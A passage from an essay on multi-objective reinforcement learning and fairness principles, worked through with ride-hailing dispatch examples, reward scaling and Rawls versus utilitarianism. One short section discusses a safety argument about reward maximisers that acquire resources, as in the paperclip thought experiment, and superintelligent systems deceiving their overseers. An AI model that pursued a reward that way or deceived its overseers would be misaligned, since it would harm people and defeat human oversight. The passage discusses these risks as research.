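The weighted sum found only the two ends of the front, as the geometry predicts. The Chebyshev result is more surprising, since that formula can in principle reach all ten outcomes. Shah and Jeewa noticed that both weighted methods sometimes found an outcome during training and later lost it, so the learning process contributed to the failures as well as the choice of weights. Hypervolume, a common measure of success, is the area on the graph between the outcomes and a fixed reference point. The weighted sum covered 97% of the full area while missing eight of the ten outcomes, so a company relying on hypervolume could easily overlook the missing compromises.

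In Shah and Jeewa's second test, Four-Room, a system collected three kinds of shape under 64 weight settings. The weighted sum did better than Chebyshev, with 12 outcomes against 9 in their table, although their text gives 14 and 11. Nobody knows the true Pareto front for this problem. Both tests use small artificial worlds, but Pareto Q-learning, the best method in the first test, couldn't run on Four-Room because the larger world had too many combinations of state and action to store.

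Weighted sums may sometimes fail because the objectives are added too early. Suppose an action is 3 points better than usual for driver pay and 3 points worse for company revenue. With equal weights these cancel to 0, and the system learns nothing about either objective. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that adding at this stage removed 60–65% of the learning signal in their experiments. Their method handles each objective separately, limits how far each can change the policy in one update, and only then applies the weights. It found a wider range of good trade-offs than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, although it still optimizes a weighted sum. This is good evidence for keeping objectives separate during training, even if the operator is willing to add them at the end.

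### Which goals a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a more general result about rules that rank all possible policies by their average discounted totals on several objectives. If any single Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, then so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Therefore, no single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of a rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem.

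Some rules for balancing objectives can't be expressed as a single reward. Suppose the rule is to maximise the smaller of two average totals. Policy A averages 10 on one objective and 0 on the other, and policy B does the reverse. Both score 0, but an even mixture of them averages (5, 5) and scores 5. Under a single reward, the mixture's average is always halfway between A's and B's, so no single reward can rank A and B equal and the mixture higher.

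The theorem also rules out giving one objective strict priority over another, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum for another. The exceptions are trivial, such as a minimum that every policy meets.

The result depends on a strict definition of expressing a goal, which requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. If a designer already knows that she wants C, and C involves no randomness, she can easily write a reward that makes it the best policy, for example by giving a point for each action C would take. Skalse and Abate use the stricter definition because training in complex settings rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly. That is a good reason, although misranking two policies that training would never produce does little harm. The theorem also assumes a fixed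 set of states. A designer who adds running totals to the state can express some of the goals the theorem excludes.

### Choosing from a set of policies

Vamplew and colleagues propose that a system should first learn a set of policies suited to different priorities. Someone then selects one, the system runs it, and an overseer reviews the results. If a city council later decides that driver pay matters more, the company can switch to another policy in the set without retraining. A dispatcher trained only on the combined reward would have no record of how each action affected pay, so it would have to be retrained with new weights. However, a vector reward covers only the objectives somebody thought to include. If it has no entry for waiting times and the council starts to care about them, the system will have to be retrained.

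Vamplew and colleagues also think this arrangement is safer. Silver and his colleagues had imagined a system that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to use tools, persuade people and even build a corporation. They used the example to illustrate how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues find it alarming and compare it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

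In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Because the system keeps these objectives separate, it can recognise that it doesn't know which trade-off people would want, and can ask someone or shut down safely. They admit that a superintelligent system might still deceive its overseers.

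This part of the case rests on argument rather than experiments. Keeping objectives separate doesn't correct a badly measured one, and a system that maximises three flawed numbers may do as much harm as one that maximises their sum. Separate figures do make some problems easier to notice, but a company can log them while still training on the sum, so this benefit doesn't require a vector reward.

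Learning a set of policies also takes more computation. In Shah and Jeewa's tests, going from two objectives to three raised the number of weight settings from 11 to 64. Ambadkar and colleagues reduce the computation by training one policy that takes the weights as an input, so the user can change them while it is running. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) learn a set of fair policies because a policy trained for one user's preferences doesn't carry over to users with different ones. Somebody still has to choose from the set. A manager can compare policies on a graph when there are two objectives, but may find the list confusing when there are six.

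### Constraints and strict priorities

Many operators find it more natural to set a limit than a weight. For example, the company might maximise its revenue while ensuring that the drivers earn at least $3,000 in an evening. Of our three policies, B fails this condition and C earns the company more than A, so C is the best choice. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) presents a framework for problems that combine several objectives with such constraints.

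A common way to train such a system turns the limit back into a weight. In thousands of dollars, the reward becomes

company revenue + λ(driver pay − 3)

where λ, the multiplier, is a number that the algorithm adjusts. When drivers earn less than 3, it raises λ, and when they earn more, it lowers λ. The operator chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the weight.

In our example, A scores 7λ, B scores 10 − 3λ and C scores 4 + λ. When λ is below 1, B scores highest and the drivers earn too little. When λ is above 1, A scores highest and they earn more than the limit requires. The algorithm moves λ back and forth around 1 and never chooses C, because even at λ = 1 C scores 5 while A and B score 7. If the system ends up using A on 30% of evenings and B on 70%, the average is (3, 7). That satisfies a limit on average pay and earns the company more than C would, but the drivers earn nothing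 on most evenings. An operator who wants the limit to hold every evening has to write that into the constraint, and this method may then fail to find C.

The final value of λ is still useful. Here it shows that raising the drivers' guaranteed average by a dollar costs the company a dollar. If λ were 20, the same raise would cost the company $20, and the operator might want to reconsider the limit, or at least know what it costs. Without checking λ, she could miss a very steep exchange rate, just as she could with a weighted sum.

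Strict priority, also called lexical priority, is more rigid. The system maximises the most important objective first and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If driver pay comes first, the company must choose A, even if A pays drivers only slightly more than the next-best policy.

People more often want this kind of priority for safety. A very large weight can imitate it when differences in safety come in fixed steps, but not when they can be arbitrarily small. Suppose avoiding a crash counts as much as $1 billion of revenue. Lowering the expected number of crashes by one billionth is then worth $1, so the weighted sum would give up that reduction for $2 of revenue, which strict priority would never allow.

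Few operators would want to follow it so literally. Two policies almost never have exactly the same expected number of crashes, so revenue would almost never count. The obvious fix is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make preferences circular. Suppose the operator ignores any difference of less than one crash a year, and has these policies:

| Policy | Expected crashes a year | Annual revenue |
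|---|---|---|
| P | 10.0 | $1 million |
| Q | 10.9 | $2 million |
| R | 11.8 | $3 million |

She prefers Q to P and R to Q, because the differences in safety are small enough to ignore and the revenue is higher. But she prefers P to R, because R's 1.8 additional crashes are too many to ignore. If she sets a fixed maximum, such as 11 crashes a year, she avoids these circular preferences and chooses Q.

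### Values that resist comparison

Setting weights, limits or priorities requires someone to say which outcomes are better, as does choosing from a set of policies. Some philosophers doubt that there is always an answer. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) apply this doubt to the reward hypothesis, because the completeness axiom rules out incomparable outcomes. They suggest that happiness and justice might not be comparable, and that a walk on the beach and eating breakfast might have no common measure. They want researchers to know what using rewards rules out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, without abandoning rewards.

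In the 1980s, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for whether two options are equally good or can't be compared. A driver choosing between a shift that pays $200 and her daughter's school concert may think neither is better. If they were equally good, raising the pay to $210 should make the shift better. But she may still think neither is better, in which case the original options weren't equal. Raz called such options incommensurable. He also thought that valuing something properly involves refusing to make certain comparisons, so that a person willing to put a price on a friendship misunderstands what friendship is.

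The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par". She also points out that a comparison has to be in some respect. As Abel and colleagues quote her, a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in something like length or mass. Similarly, someone who asks whether policy A is better than policy C may need to say whether she means better for keeping drivers, for the company's survival or for the city.

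A sceptic could say that the driver is merely unsure which option is better, and would perhaps find out if she thought for longer. Raz's test can't exclude this, because people hesitate in the same way whether they don't know the answer or there isn't one.

The practical reply is that people must still choose. The driver either works or goes to the concert, and the dispatcher has to send a car somewhere. Someone who watches enough of these choices can infer an exchange rate from them. Raz could answer that people may choose without having ranked the options, and could choose differently next week without making a mistake. The exchange rate would then describe what they did without obliging them to follow it in future.

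Choosing this way can lose her money. She might give up the $210 shift for the concert, since she considers neither better, and then give up the concert for the $200 shift for the same reason. She is now $10 worse off, although she never accepted an option she thought worse than the one she had. She can protect herself by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up, but she has to remember those options. A dispatcher making thousands of choices a night would need a similar memory or a fixed weight. An operator who thinks driver pay and riders' time are incommensurable can still set that weight, as long as she defends it as a decision and doesn't claim to have measured what a minute of waiting is worth.

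## Three fairness principles and the case for each

An operator who defends a weight as a decision needs reasons for it, and fairness is an obvious source of them. The three fairness principles on the Harvard slides can lead to very different recommendations, as a small example shows.

A city has $100 of travel credit to divide between two residents, Ruth and Omar. Ruth can take any car and pays $1 a mile. Omar uses a wheelchair and pays $4 a mile for accessible cars. Each person's utility, meaning how well off the credit makes them, is twice the square root of the miles they can travel, so each extra mile adds less than the one before. With x dollars, Ruth can travel x miles, so her utility is 2√x. Omar can travel x/4 miles, so his utility is 2√(x/4), or √x.

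| Rule | Credit for Ruth and Omar | Miles | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | $80 and $20 | 80 and 5 | 17.9 and 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Maximin | $20 and $80 | 20 and 20 | 8.9 and 8.9 | 17.9 |
| Equal credit | $50 and $50 | 50 and 12.5 | 14.1 and 7.1 | 21.2 |

When Ruth and Omar each have $50, another dollar adds about 0.14 to her utility and 0.07 to his, so moving a dollar from him to her raises total utility. Further transfers keep raising it until she has $80, when another dollar would add about 0.11 for either of them. The division with the largest total therefore equalises marginal benefit, which is one possible meaning of "equal marginal gain". The term can also mean that both people gain the same amount of utility over what they would have had anyway. In that case, if both start from zero, each gains 8.9, and the division is the same as under maximin.

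### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

In his 1971 book on justice, John Rawls made the best-known case for giving priority to the worst-off. He imagined people in an "original position", choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they compare the main theories of justice and choose the one that best serves their own interests. Unlike Harsanyi's impartial observer, who makes a similar choice with an equal chance of being anyone, they have no probabilities for the positions they might occupy.

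Rawls thought they would agree on two principles. One guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, and no economic gain can justify giving these up. The other requires fair equality of opportunity and includes the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only when they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged".

The argument can look like simple caution. People who might turn out to be anyone, and who can't estimate their chances, could pick the society with the best worst position. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought this rule, called maximin, was a terrible way to make decisions. Suppose you live in New York and can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means flying there. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so anyone who follows maximin must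 take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

This is a good reason not to use maximin for personal decisions under risk, but it is a weaker objection to Rawls's view about distribution. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the rule for choosing under uncertainty and the principle of fair distribution "two very different things", and gave reasons for the principle that did not depend on the rule.

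Rawls also came to accept that caution alone couldn't establish the difference principle. A society could guarantee equal liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and then maximise utility above that minimum. He called this restricted utility. Nobody choosing it would risk an intolerable life, so a cautious person could accept it.

Rawls's main argument against restricted utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, was about reciprocity. The argument can be illustrated with three economies, each with equal numbers of unskilled workers and professionals. In economy A everyone earns $20,000. In B the workers earn $30,000 and the professionals $60,000. In C the workers earn $27,000 and the professionals $90,000. Both groups earn more in B than in A, but moving from B to C gives each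 professional another $30,000 and costs each worker $3,000. The difference principle selects B, while restricted utility with a minimum of $25,000 would probably select C.

Rawls expected the workers in C to realise that society had sacrificed their interests to make others richer, and to become resentful, lose self-respect and withdraw from politics. He thought people in the original position couldn't agree to such terms in good faith. He also expected endless disputes over the size of the minimum, which the difference principle avoids by setting a definite standard.

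Much of this is conjecture about psychology. The workers in C have never lived in B and may not know or mind that it would have paid them more. Rawls assumed that everyone knows which principles their society follows. That makes resentment more likely, but people can know the principles without being able to tell which economy would satisfy those principles.

### Basic institutions and single rides

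A dispatcher that applies maximin to each trip departs from Rawls's theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, his subject was the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. He wanted lawmakers to apply the difference principle when organising the economy and property, but he didn't want judges to enforce it as a constitutional right.

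He also measured advantage by primary goods rather than utility. These are things he presumed every rational person wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. The least advantaged are a class of people who can expect few of these goods, such as unskilled workers or those on half the median income, so one bad evening doesn't put a driver among them. A ride-hailing company can still borrow his principle, but it needs its own argument for applying it to a match between one driver and one rider, especially when it knows nothing about their other income.

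### Leximin and the price of absolute priority

Maximin compares only the worst-off people, so it ranks the utilities (2, 2) and (2, 10) equally, although (2, 10) makes one person better off without making the other worse off. Leximin fixes this by breaking ties with the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Shenoy and Martin set out the version that Rawls included in his book. In Gibson's three-person example in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, leximin ranks (6, 6, 2) above (55, 5, 2). The worst-off person has 2 either way, so the ranking depends on the second worst-off person, who has 6 instead of 5, even though the best-off person loses 49.

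Sen's lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) shows how a concern for equality leads to leximin. Suppose we always prefer two middling utilities to two extreme ones, such as (3, 2) to (10, 1). Suppose we also prefer any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and don't care which person has which utility. Then any method that ranks every pair of outcomes using only the utilities in that pair must be leximin.

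However, this method ignores how much people gain or lose. It ranks (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1). Sen adds that it ignores how many people lose, so a small gain for the worst-off person outweighs losses to a billion others who remain better off.

One compromise gives the worse-off person priority when only two people's interests conflict, but lets the number of people affected count in larger conflicts. Sen reports a proof that, under the same technical conditions, this compromise reduces to full leximin. For example, a poor driver might gain $1 while ten richer drivers each lose $100, with dollars treated as units of utility. This change can be split into ten steps, each of which gives the poor driver 10 cents and takes $100 from one richer driver. Each step affects only two people, so the poor driver has priority every time. Taken together, the steps imply that her $1 gain outweighs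 the richer drivers' total loss of $1,000.

Rawls replied to examples of this kind that he meant his principle for real economies, where the fortunes of different classes are linked and such lopsided choices rarely arise. This reply is reasonable for tax law but weaker for dispatching, because a system that makes thousands of matches a night may well encounter cases where sending a car across the city saves the worst-off rider one minute and makes ten other riders each wait five minutes longer.

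### The case for total benefit

Utilitarians hold that a benefit matters equally whoever receives it. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that one person's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". If a shorter wait does as much good for a banker as for a cleaner, it should count the same for both, and if it does that much good for twenty people, it should count twenty times as much. So adding up the benefits seems the natural way to treat everyone equally.

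Twentieth-century utilitarians made the same claim more forcefully. Sen quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that "giving equal weight to the equal interests of all the parties" leads to utilitarianism. Harsanyi accused Rawls of discriminating against the legitimate needs of people fortunate in money, health or talent. If a ride service gave absolute priority to the poorest riders, a well-off woman on her way to hospital might have to wait while a poorer man was driven to the cinema.

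Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums supports this principle. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) gives another argument, based on timing. Suppose a city doesn't yet know whether next year's transport subsidy will be large or small. It can decide now how to divide the money in each case, or wait until it knows the amount. If a rule always gives people the same expected utilities whether the city decides now or later, and never chooses an outcome when everyone would prefer another, the rule must be utilitarian.

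Maximising total benefit often means moving money from rich to poor because, as the London Review of Books' *Freer than others* explains, an additional sum is worth more to people who have less. If Omar paid the same fare as Ruth, maximising the total and maximin would both give them $50 each. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because it depends on the two people turning money into well-being equally well.

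With his actual fare, Omar gets less from each dollar and therefore receives fewer dollars. In Sen's own, very similar example, a disabled man gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income, and a utilitarian division also gives him the smaller income, so he is doubly worse off.

Sen limits the objection to people who are worse off and also gain less from an extra dollar. People who are badly off often gain the most from extra money, and then a utilitarian will favour them. If Omar needed $20 to reach a clinic and would be in severe pain until he got there, a utilitarian would almost certainly pay for the trip first.

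A utilitarian can answer that favouring Omar takes more from Ruth than it gives him. Moving from the largest total to the maximin division raises his utility by 4.5 and lowers hers by 8.9, and she could fairly ask why his well-being should count for twice as much as hers. Sen claims only that disadvantage should have some weight, not that the worse-off person should always win. That is enough to reject a rule that gives disadvantage no weight, and it is hard to resist when Ruth can travel 80 miles and Omar only 5.

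The city may also have a better use for the money. If $30 would equip enough cars with ramps for Omar to pay the ordinary fare, the city could divide the remaining $70 equally. Each of them could then travel 35 miles, for a utility of 11.8. The total would be 23.7, higher than in any row of the table, and the worst-off person would do better than under the maximin division, so the ramps would be the better choice under both principles.

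Rawls also objected that a sum of satisfactions has to include the pleasure some people take in discriminating against others. A dispatcher trained on passenger ratings could have this problem if some passengers gave low ratings to drivers of a particular race. Harsanyi later dealt with this objection by leaving hostile preferences out of the sum. This seems right, but it means judging satisfactions by something other than their strength. Sen points out that maximin needs the same correction if it measures advantage by utility.

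### Two meanings of equal marginal gain

Economists encountered the ambiguity in "equal marginal gain" when they discussed taxes. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that taxes should require an equal sacrifice from everyone, and believed that this would also minimize the total sacrifice. Francis Edgeworth separated the two aims in 1897.

Suppose two people earn $100 and $400 a week, each has a utility equal to the square root of their income, and the government needs $58. If the poorer person pays $19 and the richer one $39, each loses one unit of utility, going from 10 to 9 and from 20 to 19. If the richer person pays the whole $58, she loses about 1.5 units and the poorer person loses nothing, so the total sacrifice is smaller but no longer equal between them.

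Edgeworth preferred the smallest total sacrifice, as did Arthur Pigou in the 1920s. If everyone had the same utility function and total income were fixed, this preference would justify taxing the highest incomes until all incomes were equal. Neither recommended going that far, because heavy taxes would discourage work and saving.

Edgeworth's rule equalises the sacrifice from the last dollar of tax, at least among those who pay. Its counterpart for benefits is equal marginal benefit, which Sen calls utilitarian equality. When people can divide the good finely and each extra unit helps a little less, equal marginal benefit is a condition for maximising total benefit, so the arguments already given for and against total benefit apply here too. The Harvard slides list "equal marginal gain" as a separate principle, but they probably mean equal gains, since otherwise the list would contain the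 same principle twice.

Equal marginal benefit is still a useful test. An operator can ask whether one more free car would do more good in the north of a city or in the south, and keep moving cars until it would do equal good in either. But the test can mislead when a resource brings no benefit below some threshold. If two people each need a full licence fee to start driving, and the city has enough money for one, it could give each of them half. One more dollar would then help neither of them, so their marginal benefits would be equal, but neither would get a licence.

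The test also requires information that companies seldom have. A platform has a record of what a driver earned last night, but it can only estimate how much one more fare would have helped her, because that fare never happened.

The equal gains principle comes from bargaining theory, which studies how people share the benefits of an agreement that any of them can refuse. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes a rule that Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977. Everyone should gain the same amount of utility over what they would have without an agreement, and this shared gain should be as large as possible. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the idea to larger groups and described it as equal compensation for cooperating. The principle suits ride-hailing fairly well, since drivers and passengers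 need each other.

Kalai proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, as Kıbrıs explains. Three are fairly mild: people shouldn't settle for an agreement when another would make all of them better off, people in identical positions should get identical results, and adding a constant to someone's utilities shouldn't affect the choice. The fourth condition is much stronger. It requires that nobody lose when better agreements become possible.

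Total benefit doesn't meet this fourth condition. Suppose Ruth's fare falls from $1 to 25 cents a mile, so that every division of the credit is at least as good for her as before and no worse for Omar. A utilitarian would now give her about $94 and cut Omar's share from $20 to $6, because each dollar buys her four times as many miles as before. Under equal gains, both utilities would rise from 8.9 to 9.7.

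*Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) derives equal gains from a different set of conditions, including one about bargaining in stages. Myerson's later paper on timing weakened the requirement that had led to utilitarianism, so that nobody should expect to lose by settling a division in advance. He also assumed that removing an option nobody chose should not change the outcome. Under these conditions, a rule that leaves no available improvement unused must either maximise total utility or equalise gains.

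The most serious objection to equal gains is that the result depends on the starting point. Suppose that if Ruth and Omar can't agree, she keeps $25 of credit and he gets nothing, so her baseline utility is 10 and his is 0. A division of $64 and $36 gives them utilities of 16 and 6, so each gains 6. Maximin would still give Omar $80. Saglam credits the rule of choosing the highest equal utilities to both Rawls and Kalai, but Kalai's rule produces that result only when everyone starts at the same utility.

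Critics can therefore say that equal gains protects Ruth's advantage whether or not she deserves it. Defenders usually reply that people won't cooperate for less than they could get on their own. That makes equal gains a sensible principle for sharing the proceeds of a new agreement, but a poor one for correcting an old injustice. For example, if a better dispatcher raises one driver's pay from $10 to $12 an hour and another's from $25 to $27, both gain $2 an hour and the gap between them is still $15.

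Equal gains also needs a common scale. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a country that wants to join it bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, and the rule sets the tariff at ½. Doubling the numbers that represent the Union's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, but it raises the tariff to ⅔, which benefits the other country. Maximin and total benefit also need a common scale when they compare people's utilities, so this problem isn't a reason to prefer either of them to equal gains. Somebody has to justify the factor of 2 in Ruth's utility before we can use any of these calculations to decide what she and Omar should get.

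### Who is worst off in ride-hailing?

An operator applying maximin has to identify the worst-off people. Donohue's class notes distinguish the people whom a system makes worst off from those who are least well off in society. These can be different people. A taxi driver who loses a third of her trade to a ride-hailing service may be the person it harms most and still earn more than many of its drivers.

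Low-paid drivers come closest to Rawls's description of the least advantaged as people in the lowest income class who do their share of the work. He left the needs of severely disabled people to separate principles on health care and opportunity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists disability among the questions he initially set aside. Rawls worried that hard cases could distort moral judgement by arousing pity. Sen answered that leaving out hard cases for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

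Sen also doubted that either primary goods or utility could identify everyone in need. If Ruth and Omar each receive $50, they have equal amounts of a primary good, but she can travel 50 miles and he can travel only 12.5. Sen called focusing on goods, rather than on what they do for people, a form of "fetishism". An operator who equalises utility may also give Omar no extra help, because he may be as satisfied as Ruth if he is cheerful by temperament or has learned to expect little.

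Sen therefore proposed looking at basic capabilities, meaning whether people can do basic things such as move about, feed themselves and take part in community life. This is attractive for a transport service, which sells the ability to move about. The measure still requires weights, because somebody has to compare being able to travel with being able to eat, and Sen expected the answer to vary between societies. Cohen's *Equality of What?*, a response to Sen's lecture, instead proposed equality of "access to advantage".

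The choice of measure can decide who gets help under maximin. A woman who can't drive and lives far from a bus stop may earn more than the driver who takes her to work, yet lose her job if he doesn't come. He is worse off if we measure income, but she is worse off if we measure the ability to get around. If the company raises fares by $2 and passes all of it to drivers, the change helps him at her expense. Someone has to decide how to compare the two before maximin can be used to judge whether this is an improvement.

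Company records may not be much help in identifying who is in need. RideSkill's optional rule favours drivers who have earned less than the fleet average, but a driver with low earnings on the platform may be a student who works on Fridays, and one near the average may be supporting four children. Wheelchair users can be even harder to find in the data, because people who have learned that no accessible car will come stop requesting one, and their need then doesn't appear in waiting times or cancellation counts.

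## What equal weights trade against each other

The equally weighted reward on Harvard's slides adds company earnings (C), driver earnings (D) and rides (N), so an operator can use it without working out who is worst off. Using it still commits her to the judgements that it doesn't matter how the company and its drivers divide a fare, and that a completed ride is worth one dollar on top of whatever the rider pays.

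### The commission cancels out

Suppose every dollar of fares goes either to the company or to a driver. If F is the total of all fares in an hour and the company keeps a share s, then C = sF and D = (1 − s)F, so

R = sF + (1 − s)F + N = F + N

The commission has dropped out of the reward, which is why the low, medium and high commissions in the first example all scored 10,600. Now take four policies for a service that has 100 drivers at work:

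| Policy | Rides per hour | Fare | Commission | Company | Drivers | Pay per driver | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 150 | $20 | 25% | $750 | $2,250 | $22.50 | 3,150 |
| P2 | 150 | $20 | 45% | $1,350 | $1,650 | $16.50 | 3,150 |
| P3 | 240 | $12.25 | 25% | $735 | $2,205 | $22.05 | 3,180 |
| P4 | 110 | $30 | 25% | $825 | $2,475 | $24.75 | 3,410 |

P2 takes $6 an hour from every driver and scores the same as P1. A designer who included driver earnings to protect drivers has therefore not protected them from a higher commission. If drivers quit because of it, fares and rides would fall, and so would the reward. But in a city where many people are looking for work, the company might replace them and lose nothing.

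One possible defence is that the dispatcher should not set the commission. People could fix the company's share in a contract, and the dispatcher would then maximize the total. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison of P1 with P2, but it treats total fares as a benefit to everyone, even though riders pay them. If the fare rose from $20 to $21 and nobody stopped riding, the reward would rise by 150, but riders would lose exactly what the company and drivers gained.

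This is also why P4 comes first. It provides 40 fewer rides than P1 but collects $300 more in fares, or $7.50 for each ride lost. A ride counts for only as much as $1 in the formula, so the reward is 260 higher. The ride count still affects the ranking, since P3 collects $60 less than P1 but places above it by providing 90 more rides.

### The unit of money sets the price of a ride

If the company's accounts are in thousands of dollars and a programmer copies the figures without converting them, P1 and P2 score 3 + 150 = 153, P3 scores 242.94 and P4 scores 113.30. P3 now has the highest score and P4 the lowest. All three weights are still equal, but a ride counts for as much as $1,000 of fares. If the accounts were in yen, at 150 yen to the dollar, a ride would count for less than a cent.

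The operator has to choose a dollar value v for a ride, and each policy then scores F + vN. P4 wins if v is below $2.77, and P3 wins if it is higher. P1 can't win at any value, because v would have to be above $7.50 for P1 to beat P4 and below $0.67 for it to beat P3. P1 is Pareto-optimal on fares and rides, but it lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of unit. If the designer had used hourly pay per driver instead of the drivers' combined earnings, P1 would score 750 + 22.50 + 150 = 922.50 and P2 would score 1,516.50, the highest of the four. Raising pay by $1 an hour for 100 drivers would cost $100 but add only as much to this reward as one extra dollar for the company.

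Differences in scale can also determine which reward dominates in real training. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained language models to reason without giving them the correct answers. One reward, between 0 and 1, measured how often a model's attempts at a question gave the same answer. The other measured the model's confidence in the words it produced, on a scale that depended on the size of its vocabulary. When the researchers combined the raw rewards, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the training updates, and agreement had little effect. They then put both rewards on a common scale and gave each a weight of 0.5.

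### Scoring each objective from 0 to 1

A common way to remove the units is to give the worst available option a 0 on each objective, the best a 1, and the others a proportional score in between. P2 has the same fares and rides as P1, so we can leave it out. Among the other three, fares run from $2,940 to $3,300 and rides from 110 to 240. P1 scores 60/360 for fares and 40/130 for rides, a total of 0.47. P4 scores 1 for fares and 0 for rides, a total of 1, so it beats P1.

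Then somebody proposes a free service, which would collect no fares and provide 400 rides an hour. The company has no intention of adopting it, but it changes the best and worst values:

| Policy | Fares | Rides | Score without the free service | Score with the free service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | $3,000 | 150 | 0.47 | 1.05 |
| P3 | $2,940 | 240 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| P4 | $3,300 | 110 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
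| Free service | $0 | 400 | not included | 1.00 |

P1 now beats P4, although neither policy has changed. Under this method, the dollar value of a ride is the range of fares divided by the range of rides. At first it was $360/130, or $2.77. Adding the free service raises it to $3,300/290, or $11.38, which is above the $7.50 at which P1 overtakes P4.

Rescaling also makes the reward depend on the commission again, though nobody chose how. Over the original four policies, the company's earnings vary by $615 and the drivers' by $825. So if the designer rescales C, D and N separately, a dollar for the company counts for about a third more than a dollar for the drivers, and P2 scores 1.31 to P1's 1.06.

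The designer can keep new proposals from changing the scores of old ones by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at $0 and $5,000 for fares and at 0 and 500 for rides. With equal weights, those ends make a ride worth $10, so she still has to defend that exchange rate.

### What a weight means without a range

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with several objectives, have warned about this for decades. Keeney wrote in 1992 that paying too little attention to ranges was "the most common critical mistake", as Baron (2000) reports in *Measuring value tradeoffs*. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) identifies 12 mistakes in setting exchange rates between objectives.

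"Driver pay is twice as important as rides" has no definite meaning until we know how much pay is being compared with how many rides. Almost anyone would choose 100 more rides an hour over one more cent of driver pay, but would give up a single ride to double driver pay. *The benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009) therefore distinguishes an importance weight, based on how important a category seems in general, from a swing weight, based on how much it matters to move the category from its worst value to its best.

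To find swing weights for the three policies, we could ask the operator whether she would rather go from 110 rides to 240 or from $2,940 in fares to $3,300. If she says the change in rides matters twice as much, rides get a weight of 2 and fares a weight of 1, so a ride is worth 2 × $360/130, or $5.54. When the free service widens both ranges, she can keep that value per ride and recalculate the weights. The weight on rides falls from twice the weight on fares to about half of it, and the original policies keep their ranking.

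People rarely adjust their weights for the size of the range without help. In a 1995 study by Fischer that Baron describes, people weighed the difference between salaries of $25,000 and $35,000 against a difference in vacation days. The vacation ranged from 10 to 20 days in some comparisons and from 5 to 25 in others. The wider range should have received twice the weight relative to salary, but when people simply assigned weights, its relative weight didn't increase at all. They came closer to doubling it when they compared the salary and vacation ranges directly or adjusted one until both mattered equally.

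Even direct questions can give unstable answers. Baron asked 53 people about shopping trips. They would pay about $16 extra to buy a $90 CD player 30 minutes away instead of an hour and a half away, but about $29 extra to save the same hour when buying a $270 television. When he asked how far they would travel to get the CD player for $90 instead of $110, their answers implied that an hour was worth about $40. A company that surveyed its passengers in only one of these ways could easily end up with a reward that depends on which question it asked. Baron thinks it is more promising to show people where their answers conflict and ask them to resolve the differences.

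### The price of a year of life

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index has had the same problem. It combines a country's scores for life expectancy, education and income per person, and until 2010 it was the ordinary average of the three. The Programme then switched to the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, so that a good score on one dimension would no longer fully make up for a bad score on another.

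In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's index unchanged under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was 51 cents for Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, which was less than 0.3% of its average income. It was $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. Under the formula, a year of life was therefore worth over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, while average income was 460 times as high. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents a person and shortened life expectancy by a year would raise its index.

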